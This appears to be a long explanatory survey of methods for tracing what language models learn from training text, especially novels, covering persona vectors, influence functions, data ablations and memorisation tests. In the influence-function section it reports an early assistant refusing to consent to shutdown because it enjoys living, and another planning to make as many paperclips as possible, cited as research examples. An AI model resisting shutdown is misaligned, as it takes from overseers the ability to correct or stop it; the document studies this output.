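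The classifier may simply detect the word "sold", so the test stories need to describe the sale in different ways, including some that never use the word. Researchers can also train the same classifier on an untrained network, whose activations preserve much of the input text. Only the trained model's improvement over that network counts as evidence of learning.

Even a good probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds, because later layers may not use that information. To test whether it affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to change the activations.

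Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, do this for personas, such as a malicious or a humorous character. They have a model continue texts that describe a character with the trait and texts that describe its opposite. A second model discards continuations that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations:

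v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The researchers then add a scaled copy of v to the activations while the model writes about something neutral, and measure how much more often the trait appears. A large enough change in almost any direction can disturb a model's output, so they also run controls with random and shuffled vectors. If only v produces the trait, that is good evidence that v can cause it, though the model might normally produce the trait by other means.

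Component ablation tests whether a model's behaviour depends on particular parts of its network. Researchers switch off those parts, for example by replacing their output with zero or with its average value, and repeat the behavioural test. Suppose a model prefers the consistent story ending in 85% of cases, but in only 60% after researchers switch off 20 parts that respond strongly to plot events. Switching off any other 20 parts might reduce the preference as much, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model depends on these parts in particular.

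The researchers therefore need a random control, in which they switch off 20 randomly chosen parts of the same type in the same layers and repeat this with many different selections. If the score stays between 80% and 85% in the random runs, the selected parts matter more than most. If it falls to about 60% in those runs too, the result shows only that the network is fragile. It also helps to test an unrelated ability, since parts that keep track of names will affect both stories and address lists.

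A negative result is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network can compensate for the ones that were removed. Even a clear positive result does not show whether the ability came from novels, forum threads or post-training.

### Comparing stages of training

If developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, researchers can run the same test on each one. An ability that a checkpoint has can't have come from later training, so an ability that the base model has can't have come from post-training.

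Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training evidently had not built these directions from nothing. The result broadly held for a second model family, Apertus. But the early vectors changed considerably over the rest of pretraining. Their cosine similarity to the vector at the end of pretraining was about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

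Comparing checkpoints can miss abilities in early models. Extracting a persona vector requires fluent text, so the method would miss a persona that forms before the model can write coherently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore treat their dates as upper limits on when personas form.

Comparing a base model with an assistant has a similar weakness, because the two often need different prompts. For the base model, the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. If a base model fails a test of conversation, it may lack the ability, or the prompt may not have brought it out. A success is more informative, provided the base model wasn't trained on conversations written for assistants, as Olmo 3 was during midtraining.

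Checkpoints also show only when an ability appears. They don't identify the text responsible for it, because the model is usually trained on a mixture of web pages, books and code throughout pretraining.

### Tracing an output to documents

The most literal way to find a source is to search the corpus for the model's own words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens of an open model and returns results in about 4.5 seconds. It works in five steps:

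1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the ones made up of many or rare tokens, up to a number equal to about 5% of the answer's length in tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and the answer, giving rare words more weight.

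In one example, the model wrote a Tolkien-style story containing the words "I'm going on an adventure", which the tool matched to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The fan fiction is a plausible source, but the model could have learned such a common phrase from many other pages. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes.

Word-for-word search also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method on code snippets with renamed variables when the snippets were longer than 15 tokens. Each new name breaks one long match into short ones that many documents share. Renaming the characters in a story would presumably cause the same problem.

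Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how much a model's output would change if the corpus contained one more copy of a given document, without training the model again. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled up this older statistical technique to models with as many as 52 billion parameters. The calculation goes as follows:

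1. Choose an output, and let f be its log probability. The gradient ∇f gives the change in f for a small change in each of the model's weights θ.
2. Take a training document z with loss L(z). The gradient ∇L(z) shows which way training on this document would push the weights.
3. Correct for how firmly the rest of the corpus holds the weights in place. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains this information, and multiplying by its inverse shrinks pushes in directions that the corpus holds firmly.
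4. Combine the three:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Dividing the result by the number of training documents gives the estimated change in f from one more copy of z.

A toy model with two weights shows why the third step matters. Let ∇f be (2, 1), and suppose the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the second weight as along the first, so that H has 1 and 10 on its diagonal. Document A has the loss gradient (−1, −1) and document B has (0, −4). Without the correction, A scores 3 and B scores 4, so B appears more influential. The correction divides each weight's contribution by its diagonal entry in H, which gives A a score of 2 + 1/10 = 2.1 and B a score of 4/10 = 0.4.

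Nobody can compute H exactly for a model with billions of weights, so Grosse and colleagues approximated it layer by layer. They also searched only a fraction of the corpus. Several of their examples concern role-play. In one, an early Anthropic assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential text was a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. Both texts have few words in common with the assistant's reply, but they share its theme of wanting to go on living.

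An 810-million-parameter model's top texts for the same reply merely contained words such as "continue" and "existing", and one of them was about bishops in America after the Revolution. For a reply in which the assistant planned to make as many paperclips as possible, the larger model's top results were mostly articles about the dangers of advanced AI, while one of the smaller model's was the word "paper" repeated over and over.

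Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences in the corpus, and they conclude that the larger model was imitating characters and descriptions at an abstract level. They treat the absence of influential texts about complex planning as only weak evidence against planning, because influence could be spread thinly over many documents. Their calculation covered only the pretrained model, although the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant. Since the method estimates small changes around the final weights, it could also miss documents that mattered early in training.

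In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked the method against retraining. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences containing a certain grammatical feature, such as reflexives like "himself". They then tested whether influence functions identified the removed sentences as influential when the full model got the grammar right. On average, the top results were relevant, but many didn't contain the feature itself. If this also holds for stories, the scene with Hal may be related to the assistant's plea without having taught the model to make it.

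Studies that compare influence functions with a simple word-matching search give conflicting results. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), word matching does better on some benchmarks and worse on others. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tests a related method on literary style, using a small model trained from scratch on 2 million tokens from Project Gutenberg. That is about twenty novels' worth of text, far too little to establish how the method would perform on a modern corpus.

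Most tracing methods also require access to the corpus. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models whose training data is secret, so it searches an open corpus instead for documents that activate harmful personas in those models. The researchers acknowledge that this identifies only the kind of text that may have shaped the personas. They lacked the computing budget to test this directly by training models with and without such documents.

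### Training without some of the text

Researchers can directly test what a model learns from particular text with a data ablation. They train two models that differ only in their training text, then compare them. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two BERT models, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words. One learned from Wikipedia alone, and the other from Wikipedia and the novels in BookCorpus. Each model trained on 2 billion words. The researchers tested both on Wikipedia articles that neither had seen, so any improvement from the novels was not just familiarity with fiction.

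Because both models were trained on the same number of words, the comparison shows the effect of training on novels instead of more Wikipedia. If the researchers had removed the novels without replacing them, the second model would have had less training overall, and that alone might have explained a worse score. Every data ablation involves choosing whether to replace the removed text, and the result can depend on what replaces it.

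Chance is another complication, because two models trained on the same text will differ slightly if they start from different random weights or read the documents in a different order. Sindlinger and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same starting weights. Repeating the whole comparison several times is a stronger safeguard, but it multiplies the computation required.

Removing everything relevant is also difficult. Taking out forum threads leaves the dialogue in novels, and a model may learn from the novels what it would otherwise have learned from the threads. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an example from grammar, in which earlier researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" and found that models still learned the pattern from related phrases. Other researchers inserted made-up words into the training text and found that models did not generalise from indirect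 evidence. So if an ability survives the removal of some text, that text wasn't necessary for it, but may still have contributed.

Cost limits most such experiments to small models. In their 2025 study of period prose, Underwood and colleagues pretrained a 774-million-parameter model on 26.5 billion tokens from old books. Training took eight specialised processors 90 hours, which they value at $1,440. Testing the effect of removing each of five kinds of text, with three runs per removal and three on the full corpus, would take 18 such models and about $26,000. Computing cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. At the same rate, a single 7-billion-parameter model trained on Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would cost about $2.9 million.

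Small models may not be a good guide to large ones. A model can't lose an ability it never had. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on their largest general corpus, it answered only 3.6% of the questions on a test of facts, so they trained another on Wikipedia. The contrast between bishops and Hal also suggests that small models may mostly pick up shared words while large ones pick up shared themes. If so, an experiment that removes novels from a small model's corpus could greatly understate what novels teach a large one.

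## What changes when books are added to or removed from the training text?

Adding novels to the corpus may improve a model simply because they are more text, because published books are longer and better edited than most web pages, or because stories teach the model something that other writing doesn't. Several teams have trained models with and without books, but most could rule out only one or two of these explanations, and few of their tests involved stories.

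### Adding novels to Wikipedia

The two BERT models described earlier, one trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels, come from Roland and So's *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026). Each model was trained on 2 billion words, and the second model's included 500 million from novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Roland and So took 100-word passages that were in neither model's training text, hid one word at a time, and had the models predict it from the words on both sides.

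| Unseen text | Correct guesses, Wikipedia only | Correct guesses, Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

The mixed training lowered the loss on unseen novels by 1.03 bits per word. It raised the loss on Wikipedia by about 0.23 bits per word, as calculated from the reported losses. A model trained on 500 million words of popular fiction will predict popular fiction better, so the gain on novels is weak evidence of what kind of thing the model learned.

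On Wikipedia, the mixed model did worse overall but consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "them", "know", "want", "eyes", "say", "could", "would" and "something". The names "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it lost most.

Roland and So conclude that fiction teaches a model about people. A pronoun refers to someone the text has already introduced, so they take the better predictions of pronouns as a sign that the model keeps track of people over a passage. They also connect words such as "could" and "wouldn't" with characters who discuss what might happen.

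A simpler explanation is that novels use these words far more often than encyclopedias do. If the Wikipedia-only model gives "you" a probability of 1% at every gap and the mixed model gives it 2%, the mixed model's loss is one bit lower wherever "you" is the right answer. That improvement doesn't require any information about who is speaking to whom. The mixed model's loss is slightly higher wherever another word is right, but Roland and So scored each word only where it occurred, so their score for "you" leaves out those increases.

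A minimal pair could separate the two explanations. The missing word is probably "he" in "Anna gave Tom her coat because ___ was cold" and "she" in "Tom gave Anna his coat because ___ was cold". A model that had only learned to expect more pronouns would have no advantage in choosing between "he" and "she". If the mixed model chose correctly more often, that would support the claim about persons much better than the word list does.

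Some of the improved words, such as "scorer" and the signs for pounds and euros, also fit the theory badly. Roland and So tested whether the differences were statistically reliable across passages, but they report only one pair of models. Two models trained on different samples of Wikipedia might also differ reliably on a few dozen words. Training such a pair would show how many differences to expect when neither model's training text includes novels.

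The evidence on dialogue is somewhat stronger. In the Wikipedia test passages, the contraction "wouldn't" appears only inside quotation marks. This probably reflects Wikipedia's editing rules, which discourage contractions elsewhere, though Roland and So infer from it that the mixed model's characters reason through dialogue. The pattern does suggest that training on novels helped the model predict quoted speech in factual articles, a modest form of transfer from fiction to non-fiction.

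Training on novels also changed what the models wrote. Roland and So generated fifty sentences with each model. The Wikipedia-only model produced sentences about elections, nesting birds and chart positions. About half of the mixed model's sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

Finally, Roland and So ranked passages from unseen novels by how much the mixed training had improved prediction, and kept the top-ranked passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had at least two characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the story. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and realises that he wants to argue. But Roland and So don't say how many randomly chosen passages from the same novels have at least two characters, and in popular romance that share must be large.

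Because the word counts were equal, extra text can't explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show that the model needed stories, since film subtitles and advice forums are also full of "you" and "could".

### The Norwegian experiment

*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) used much larger models and separated fiction from non-fiction. Norway's Ministry of Culture and Equality had asked the National Library for the study as evidence for a scheme to pay authors whose work is used to train language models.

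The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus of 40 billion words that left out books and newspapers under publishers' control. They then trained nine copies of it further on different selections of the omitted material, each for 10,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens. They tested every copy on 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped the tasks into nine skills, and added up the skill scores. The table shows three of the nine copies.

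| Skill | Starting model | Newspapers | Non-fiction books | Fiction books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 39.7 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 39.9 | 37.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 58.2 | 52.5 | 41.2 |
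| Summarisation | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 52.9 | 38.9 | 37.3 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 |
| Change in the total | | +6.37% | +3.22% | −1.40% |

Adding fiction or translated books lowered the total, although the paper describes fiction as the only addition that did. Its detailed scores show a 1.1% drop for translated books. Many of those are probably novels, so the two drops may be much the same result.

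Two skills, Norwegian language and translation, account for the whole advantage of newspapers in the bottom row. Together they rose by 31.2 points, more than the total gain of 26.4. On the other seven skills combined, the newspaper model lost 4.8 points and the fiction model lost 4.4, so the bottom row is not a general ranking of how much each kind of writing teaches a model. The Norwegian language tasks test comma placement, grammatical correction and idioms, and copy-edited news articles are an obvious source of correctly placed commas.

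None of the 28 tasks tests whether a model can follow a plot or write a story. The sentiment tasks use professional reviews, the summaries are of news articles, and the reading tasks consist of questions about a given passage. Even if the novels had made the model much better at inferring why characters act as they do, the total score might hardly have changed. De la Rosa and colleagues recognise this gap and call for tests of creative writing, plot understanding and descriptive language.

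Fiction's clearest benefit was to the score for variation and readability, which rose by 7.83%, more than with any other addition. The researchers describe the model's output as more diverse. However, the score combines a measure of repetition with average sentence length and the share of long words. Novels contain a lot of dialogue, where sentences and words tend to be short, so some of the gain may be in readability rather than diversity. The novels evidently changed how the model wrote, but the score doesn't measure whether it told better stories.

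Another weakness of the design is that no copy of the model continued training for 10,000 steps on the original corpus, so the comparison with the starting model cannot separate the effect of the new material from that of extra training on a narrow selection. All nine copies got worse at reading comprehension and summarisation, even those whose total scores rose. This suggests that the narrow training itself did some harm, and fiction's small overall loss may have the same cause.

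Comparing the copies with each other is fairer, since they all trained for the same number of steps. But the fiction collection had 5.3 billion words and the non-fiction collection 12.4 billion, so the fiction model trained on each of its books more than twice as often as the non-fiction model did. All the models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, so none could have learned to connect a novel's first chapter with its last.

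In another comparison, the researchers trained one model from scratch on the original corpus and another on an extended corpus with all the books and newspapers. The extended corpus raised the total score by 6.73%, but about 15 billion of its 42 billion additional words came from web pages, code and other material. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mainly on English, the extended corpus raised the total score by only 0.6%. Mistral may already have been trained on enough text, or its undisclosed training data may have included similar books.

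Post-training the two from-scratch models on nearly 5,000 example instructions also narrowed the gap between them from 27.9 points to 13.0. At least on these tests, a small set of instructions can make up for much of what a model loses when it is trained without the publishers' texts.

### Removing one source at a time

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing text in an earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They divided the Pile into nine kinds of text, then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole corpus and nine more, each without a different kind. They fine-tuned each model on the same question-answering data and tested it on 27 sets of questions.

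Removing books lowered the average by 2.7 points, although books were only 7% of the corpus. Only removing Common Crawl, which made up 27%, lowered it more. Removing OpenWeb, a collection of web pages as large as the book collection, lowered it by 1.4 points. Removing code (19% of the corpus) lowered it by 0.1 points, and removing academic papers (13%) raised it by 0.2, so the amount of text removed cannot explain these differences.

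The breakdown by subject is harder to interpret. Without books, the model lost 6.5 points on common-sense questions but gained 1.0 on questions about books. Seven of the other eight removals also raised the score on book questions, five of them by more, so the model trained on the whole corpus probably just happened to do badly on those questions. The gain is therefore weak evidence that novels don't help a model answer questions about novels.

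The same problem affects the common-sense result, because every removal lowered that score. Removing PubMed, a collection of biomedical writing, lowered it by 5.9 points, nearly as much as removing books. Medical papers seem unlikely to teach common sense almost as well as fiction does, so the size of a drop may not show how much a source teaches it. Only one model was trained on each mixture, so the results for single subjects are much less reliable than the averages.

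Longpre and colleagues also tested the effect of cleaner text. They filtered a web corpus with a classifier that rates pages higher if they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of the corpus raised the average score by 2.5 points but lowered the score on book questions by 2.2. The strictest filter, which kept 46% of the corpus, lowered the score on book questions by 6.7. Removing the highest-rated pages instead raised that score by 2.1.

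A program that prefers pages resembling books can therefore still discard material that helps a model answer questions about books. The lost material could plausibly include fan fiction and personal stories, but it wasn't identified in the study. The result is evidence against treating "clean" as a single property that explains why books are useful.

As in the other two studies, books affected the model's writing. Longpre and colleagues found that the books in the Pile contained more profanity and sexual content than its other sources, and that removing them made the model less likely to produce toxic text but slightly worse at recognising it. Removing the social category, about 1% of the corpus, changed the average question-answering score little. This is weak evidence about conversation, since none of the 27 question sets requires a model to hold one.

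Fan and colleagues later trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, varying which web sources were included. On ten standard tests, the model trained on the unfiltered corpus averaged 42.5. The model trained without sites that block AI crawlers averaged 42.8, and a third model, trained without those sites or 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6. Removing news made almost no difference here, although it was the most valuable addition in Norway. They think other sites had republished much of the news. Their tests also did not measure punctuation or translation quality.

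Two of these tests are closer to narrative than anything in the Norwegian set. In HellaSwag, a model picks the continuation that best fits an everyday scene, and all three models scored 42.0. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and the score rose from 35.4 to 37.2 when the news publishers were also dropped. Removing news therefore did not visibly harm these abilities. The study did not add or remove books, so it does not show whether novels would have improved them.

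### Books and the prediction of long texts

If books have a special value, it probably shows when a model handles long texts. A forum comment gives a model little practice in using something it read 50 pages earlier. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025) concerned a claim by thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. One of Meta's expert witnesses described books as "long but consistent", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that they help a model work with more text at once.

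The judge also wrote that there was plenty of evidence that training on books helps a model's creativity and its ability to write at length, but he cited exhibits without reporting any measurements from them. The ruling is good evidence that Meta's staff considered books valuable, since the company discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. It doesn't show how much books improved Llama, or on which tasks.

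*Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the perplexity of models whose developers had continued training them on long texts, with or without Books3, a collection of pirated books that was once part of many corpora. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits per token. A model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

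The next table shows how much perplexity increases without Books3 for a method called CEPE, calculated from the published values. The old books come from Project Gutenberg.

| Test text | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Scientific papers | 5.9% | 6.3% | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Mathematical texts | 7.2% | 4.3% | 8.4% | 7.2% |

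The performance loss from removing Books3 does not consistently grow as the text gets longer, though it should if Books3 had mainly taught the model to use distant context. The loss is also smaller on books than on papers and mathematics, though it should be greatest on books if Books3 had mainly taught the model about stories. With a second method, YaRN, perplexity rose by 9% to 13% on old books and by about 10% to 11% on scientific papers, so the effect was again not clearly larger on books.

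Han and colleagues suggest that Books3 helps because it contains well-structured texts by expert writers, with little noise. That would fit a loss across all three kinds of text, but so would an unrelated difference in training, because the CEPE figures with Books3 come from an earlier published run, while Han and colleagues produced the figures without Books3 themselves. The averages at 128K tokens also come from only ten texts.

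Both methods started from Llama 2, whose original training data already included Books3, according to the court. The comparison therefore tests the effect of further training on Books3. The figures don't show whether a model that had never seen the collection would do much worse on long texts or about as well.

### Separating the explanations

Isolating the effect of stories would require several models that share most of their training text. For example, three quarters of the corpus could be the same web text for every model, with only the last quarter varying. All the models would train on the same number of tokens, with the same amount of repetition, so none would have the advantage of more text. Comparing the models in pairs would then separate the remaining explanations.

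| Last quarter of the corpus | Compare it with | What a better result on story tests would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books | More web pages | Long, edited text helps |
| Novels | Non-fiction books | Fiction adds something beyond length and editing |
| Whole novels | The same novels, cut into passages and shuffled | Continuity over many pages helps |

Roland and So matched the amount of text but had no other books to compare with the novels. De la Rosa and colleagues compared novels with non-fiction books, but repeated them unequally and ran no story tests. Neither study shuffled the novels. Shuffling would destroy the plot but keep nearly all the words and sentences, so it would be an easy way to test whether the plot matters.

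Even comparing novels with non-fiction does not fully isolate the effect of narrative, since biographies and histories also tell stories, and novels differ from both in style. A stricter experiment would use a classifier such as NarraBERT to choose passages with high and low narrativity from the same source. The passages would need to match in length and share of dialogue, or the effects of narrative and dialogue would again be mixed together.

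The test stories would have to be new, because a model trained on a novel can sometimes recall the characters' names without following the plot. They would also have to include minimal pairs like the one about Tom's horse.

The team would have to train twelve models, three on each of four mixtures: web pages, non-fiction, whole novels and shuffled novels. This would cost about $17,000 if each model cost as much as the 774-million-parameter model of period prose described earlier.

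## Does remembering a book amount to understanding its story?

A model trained on a novel may be able to name the characters, recite sentences or list the events without working out why anything in the story happens. A model could also follow a scene from a novel it doesn't remember. Researchers have measured memory much more thoroughly than understanding. They have found that models remember a small number of famous books very well and most other books hardly at all, so success with a famous novel is a poor guide to how well a model understands stories.

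### Guessing a missing name

Suppose the novel about Tom's horse contains this passage, from which a researcher has removed one name:

> The rain had stopped by the time ___ came in from the yard. He hung the wet halter on its nail, sat down at the table and asked for his supper as if it were any other evening. Nobody mentioned the empty stall.

The pronoun shows that the missing person is male, but nothing in the passage indicates whether he is Tom, Jack or Henry. Someone who understands every sentence will still have to guess, while a model that has memorised the novel can answer "Tom". This kind of test is called a name cloze. The passage must not contain any other name, because "Anna filled his plate" would help a model that had learned only which characters appear together.

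Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) devised the test in *Speak, Memory* to find out which books OpenAI's models had memorised. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction. One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 was right for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book, but its average accuracy was very low for most kinds of fiction.

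| Kind of fiction | Names GPT-4 got right |
|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% |
| Horror | 5.4% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% |
| Romance | 2.9% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% |

GPT-4's scores tend to be higher for books whose text appears more often online. Chang and colleagues searched the web for ten-word strings from each book. For books from before 1928, the number of Google results had a rank correlation of 0.74 with GPT-4's score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For later books, which have fewer full copies online, the correlation was 0.37. Many of the strings from copyrighted books turned up on Goodreads, where readers post favourite quotations, and on sites that sell study guides. The researchers suspect that popularity explains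 both the number of search results and the score, since a widely read book is also more likely to be in the training corpus several times.

When GPT-4 or ChatGPT guessed a character's name wrongly, it was much more likely to offer a name from a book it had memorised than from one it had not. A model that remembers one novel well may therefore name that novel's characters when asked about another.

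### Recall from excerpts

A high score doesn't prove that the corpus contained the whole book. In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) used the name cloze to test recall of four novels at fourteen checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an older relative of Olmo 3 trained on the public Dolma corpus. Recall of *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho*, both in the public domain, rose noticeably near the end of training. Dolma lists its literary sources last, so the model may have reached the full texts then, but the researchers couldn't match checkpoints to parts of the corpus.

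The two copyrighted novels, *The Silmarillion* and *The Chosen*, showed no such jump. OLMo already got a name from *The Silmarillion* right at step 50,000, the first of the later checkpoints, and recall of both books then changed only gradually. This would be consistent with learning from quotations scattered across the web. But OLMo's average over all 571 English books was below 0.3%, and each book had only 100 passages, so a few lucky guesses could noticeably change these curves.

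Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can sometimes recognize the book and guess its main character without remembering the sentence. Some passages from Harry Potter, for example, contain the word "Muggles" or the character Hagrid's distinctive dialect, either of which identifies the series. The main character was the right answer in 29.48% of the English passages, while GPT-4 averaged only 6.81% across all the books. This shortcut probably also contributed to GPT-4's 98% for *Alice*, since one character dominates that book.

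ChatGPT's answers for *The Silmarillion* suggest the same thing. The correct answer was "Melkor" eight times, but ChatGPT never gave it. It answered "Aragorn" four times, always wrongly. Aragorn is a hero of *The Lord of the Rings*, by the same author, so the model seems to have identified the fictional world but not the passage.

As an alternative, the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue a passage and counted how many of the first ten tokens of its continuation matched the book. An unpublished novel, machine-translated from Chinese, scored 0.005, and the lowest-scoring of the four published novels scored 0.038. This is a pilot with only five books, but it illustrates the value of including a text that the model cannot have seen.

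### The effect of adding a book

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, used the name cloze to estimate how much a model's recall of a book improves when the book is in Books3, the pirated collection described earlier. They tested six models on 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. Comparing the two halves directly would mislead because Books3 may have more of the popular books that models also know from reviews and quotations.

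The researchers used publication years to get around this problem. Books3 has a great many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2018, probably because of when the pirate library behind it was most active. Suppose 70% of the sampled books from 2013 are in Books3, but only 20% of those from 2022. If a model gets 12% of names right for the 2013 books and 10.5% for the 2022 books, the estimated effect of including a book is:

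(12 − 10.5) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 3 percentage points

These numbers are invented, but the study's regression applies the same idea to all the years at once. Inclusion raised accuracy by an estimated 2.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 2.3 for GPT-4o, or 23% and 21% of their average scores. The estimated gains were between 1.0 and 1.3 points for Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no measurable gain.

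The effect was larger for less popular books. Jia and Nagaraj explain that a model can learn about a famous book from many other pages, but the full text of an obscure book may be the model's only source. The estimated effect was negative for the most popular books, a result they call puzzling.

The method works only if, after controlling for popularity, publication year affects recall only through Books3. This is doubtful for the newest books, because the sample runs to 2023 but GPT-3.5's training data ends in 2021. A book from 2022 is therefore missing from all its sources, not just Books3. Controlling for the number of Goodreads reviews barely changed the estimates, but it can't fully correct for this. Some of the apparent effect of Books3 may come from other text about the older books.

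In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to the researchers describing their result as an effect on "performance". He argues that the name cloze measures memorisation, and that people value models for other abilities, such as summarising, combining ideas and following instructions. He considers these abilities "largely orthogonal" to recalling a masked name. A 23% gain in recall therefore doesn't mean that a model writes or reasons 23% better.

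Sag is right to object to the broad label. Even the largest gain is fewer than three extra names per hundred passages, and about 70% of the books with a listed genre were non-fiction, so the result isn't mainly about stories. Jia and Nagaraj also describe the test as narrow. But Sag's objection doesn't affect their estimate of recall, and he offers no measurements showing that recall is unrelated to the abilities he lists.

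The separation between recall and performance could also mean that books help models more than name cloze scores suggest. Longpre and colleagues found that removing books from the pretraining data lowered the average question-answering score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The Llama model that showed no gain in name recall was more than five times that size. Small models may well learn something useful from books without being able to recall the characters' names.

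### Reciting a novel

Another way to measure memory is to calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a book's exact words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 consecutive tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

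p = P(w₅₁ | w₁ … w₅₀) × P(w₅₂ | w₁ … w₅₁) × … × P(w₁₀₀ | w₁ … w₉₉)

The product falls quickly unless each token's probability is close to 100%. If every token has a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which still requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, then measured the share of its text that fell within at least one memorised continuation.

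The next table uses stricter thresholds than 0.1%. At the 50% threshold, the model would produce the exact continuation at least half the time on average. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | First Harry Potter book, p at least 1% | First Harry Potter book, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.12% |
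| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, which includes both novels, so having a book in the corpus doesn't guarantee that a model memorises it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, so the average hides how much memorisation varies between books. Models of similar size also differed. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, and Qwen 2.5 72B only about 5.8%.

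The measured share of memorised text depends on how much of the book the model is given first. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved* at the 0.1% threshold when given 50 tokens of the novel, and nearly 80% when given 800. A model can therefore score low on the standard test and still have memorised a good deal of a book.

Cooper and colleagues checked their method on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages the model could reproduce were the copyright notice and popular quotations. No other continuation had a probability of even one in a quadrillion. By contrast, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book so thoroughly that the researchers could generate a nearly complete copy from its opening words alone.

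Even reciting a book doesn't show that the model follows the story. Each word of a memorised book is predictable from the words just before it, so a large enough table listing which word comes after each sequence of words could recite the book too. The table would contain no information about what Harry knows or why he acts as he does, beyond what the listed words state.

These experiments used models that continue text, because assistants tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. Post-training can make memorised text harder to extract without erasing it, and researchers reported in 2026 that later fine-tuning can make it easier to extract again.

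### Remembering the plot in other words

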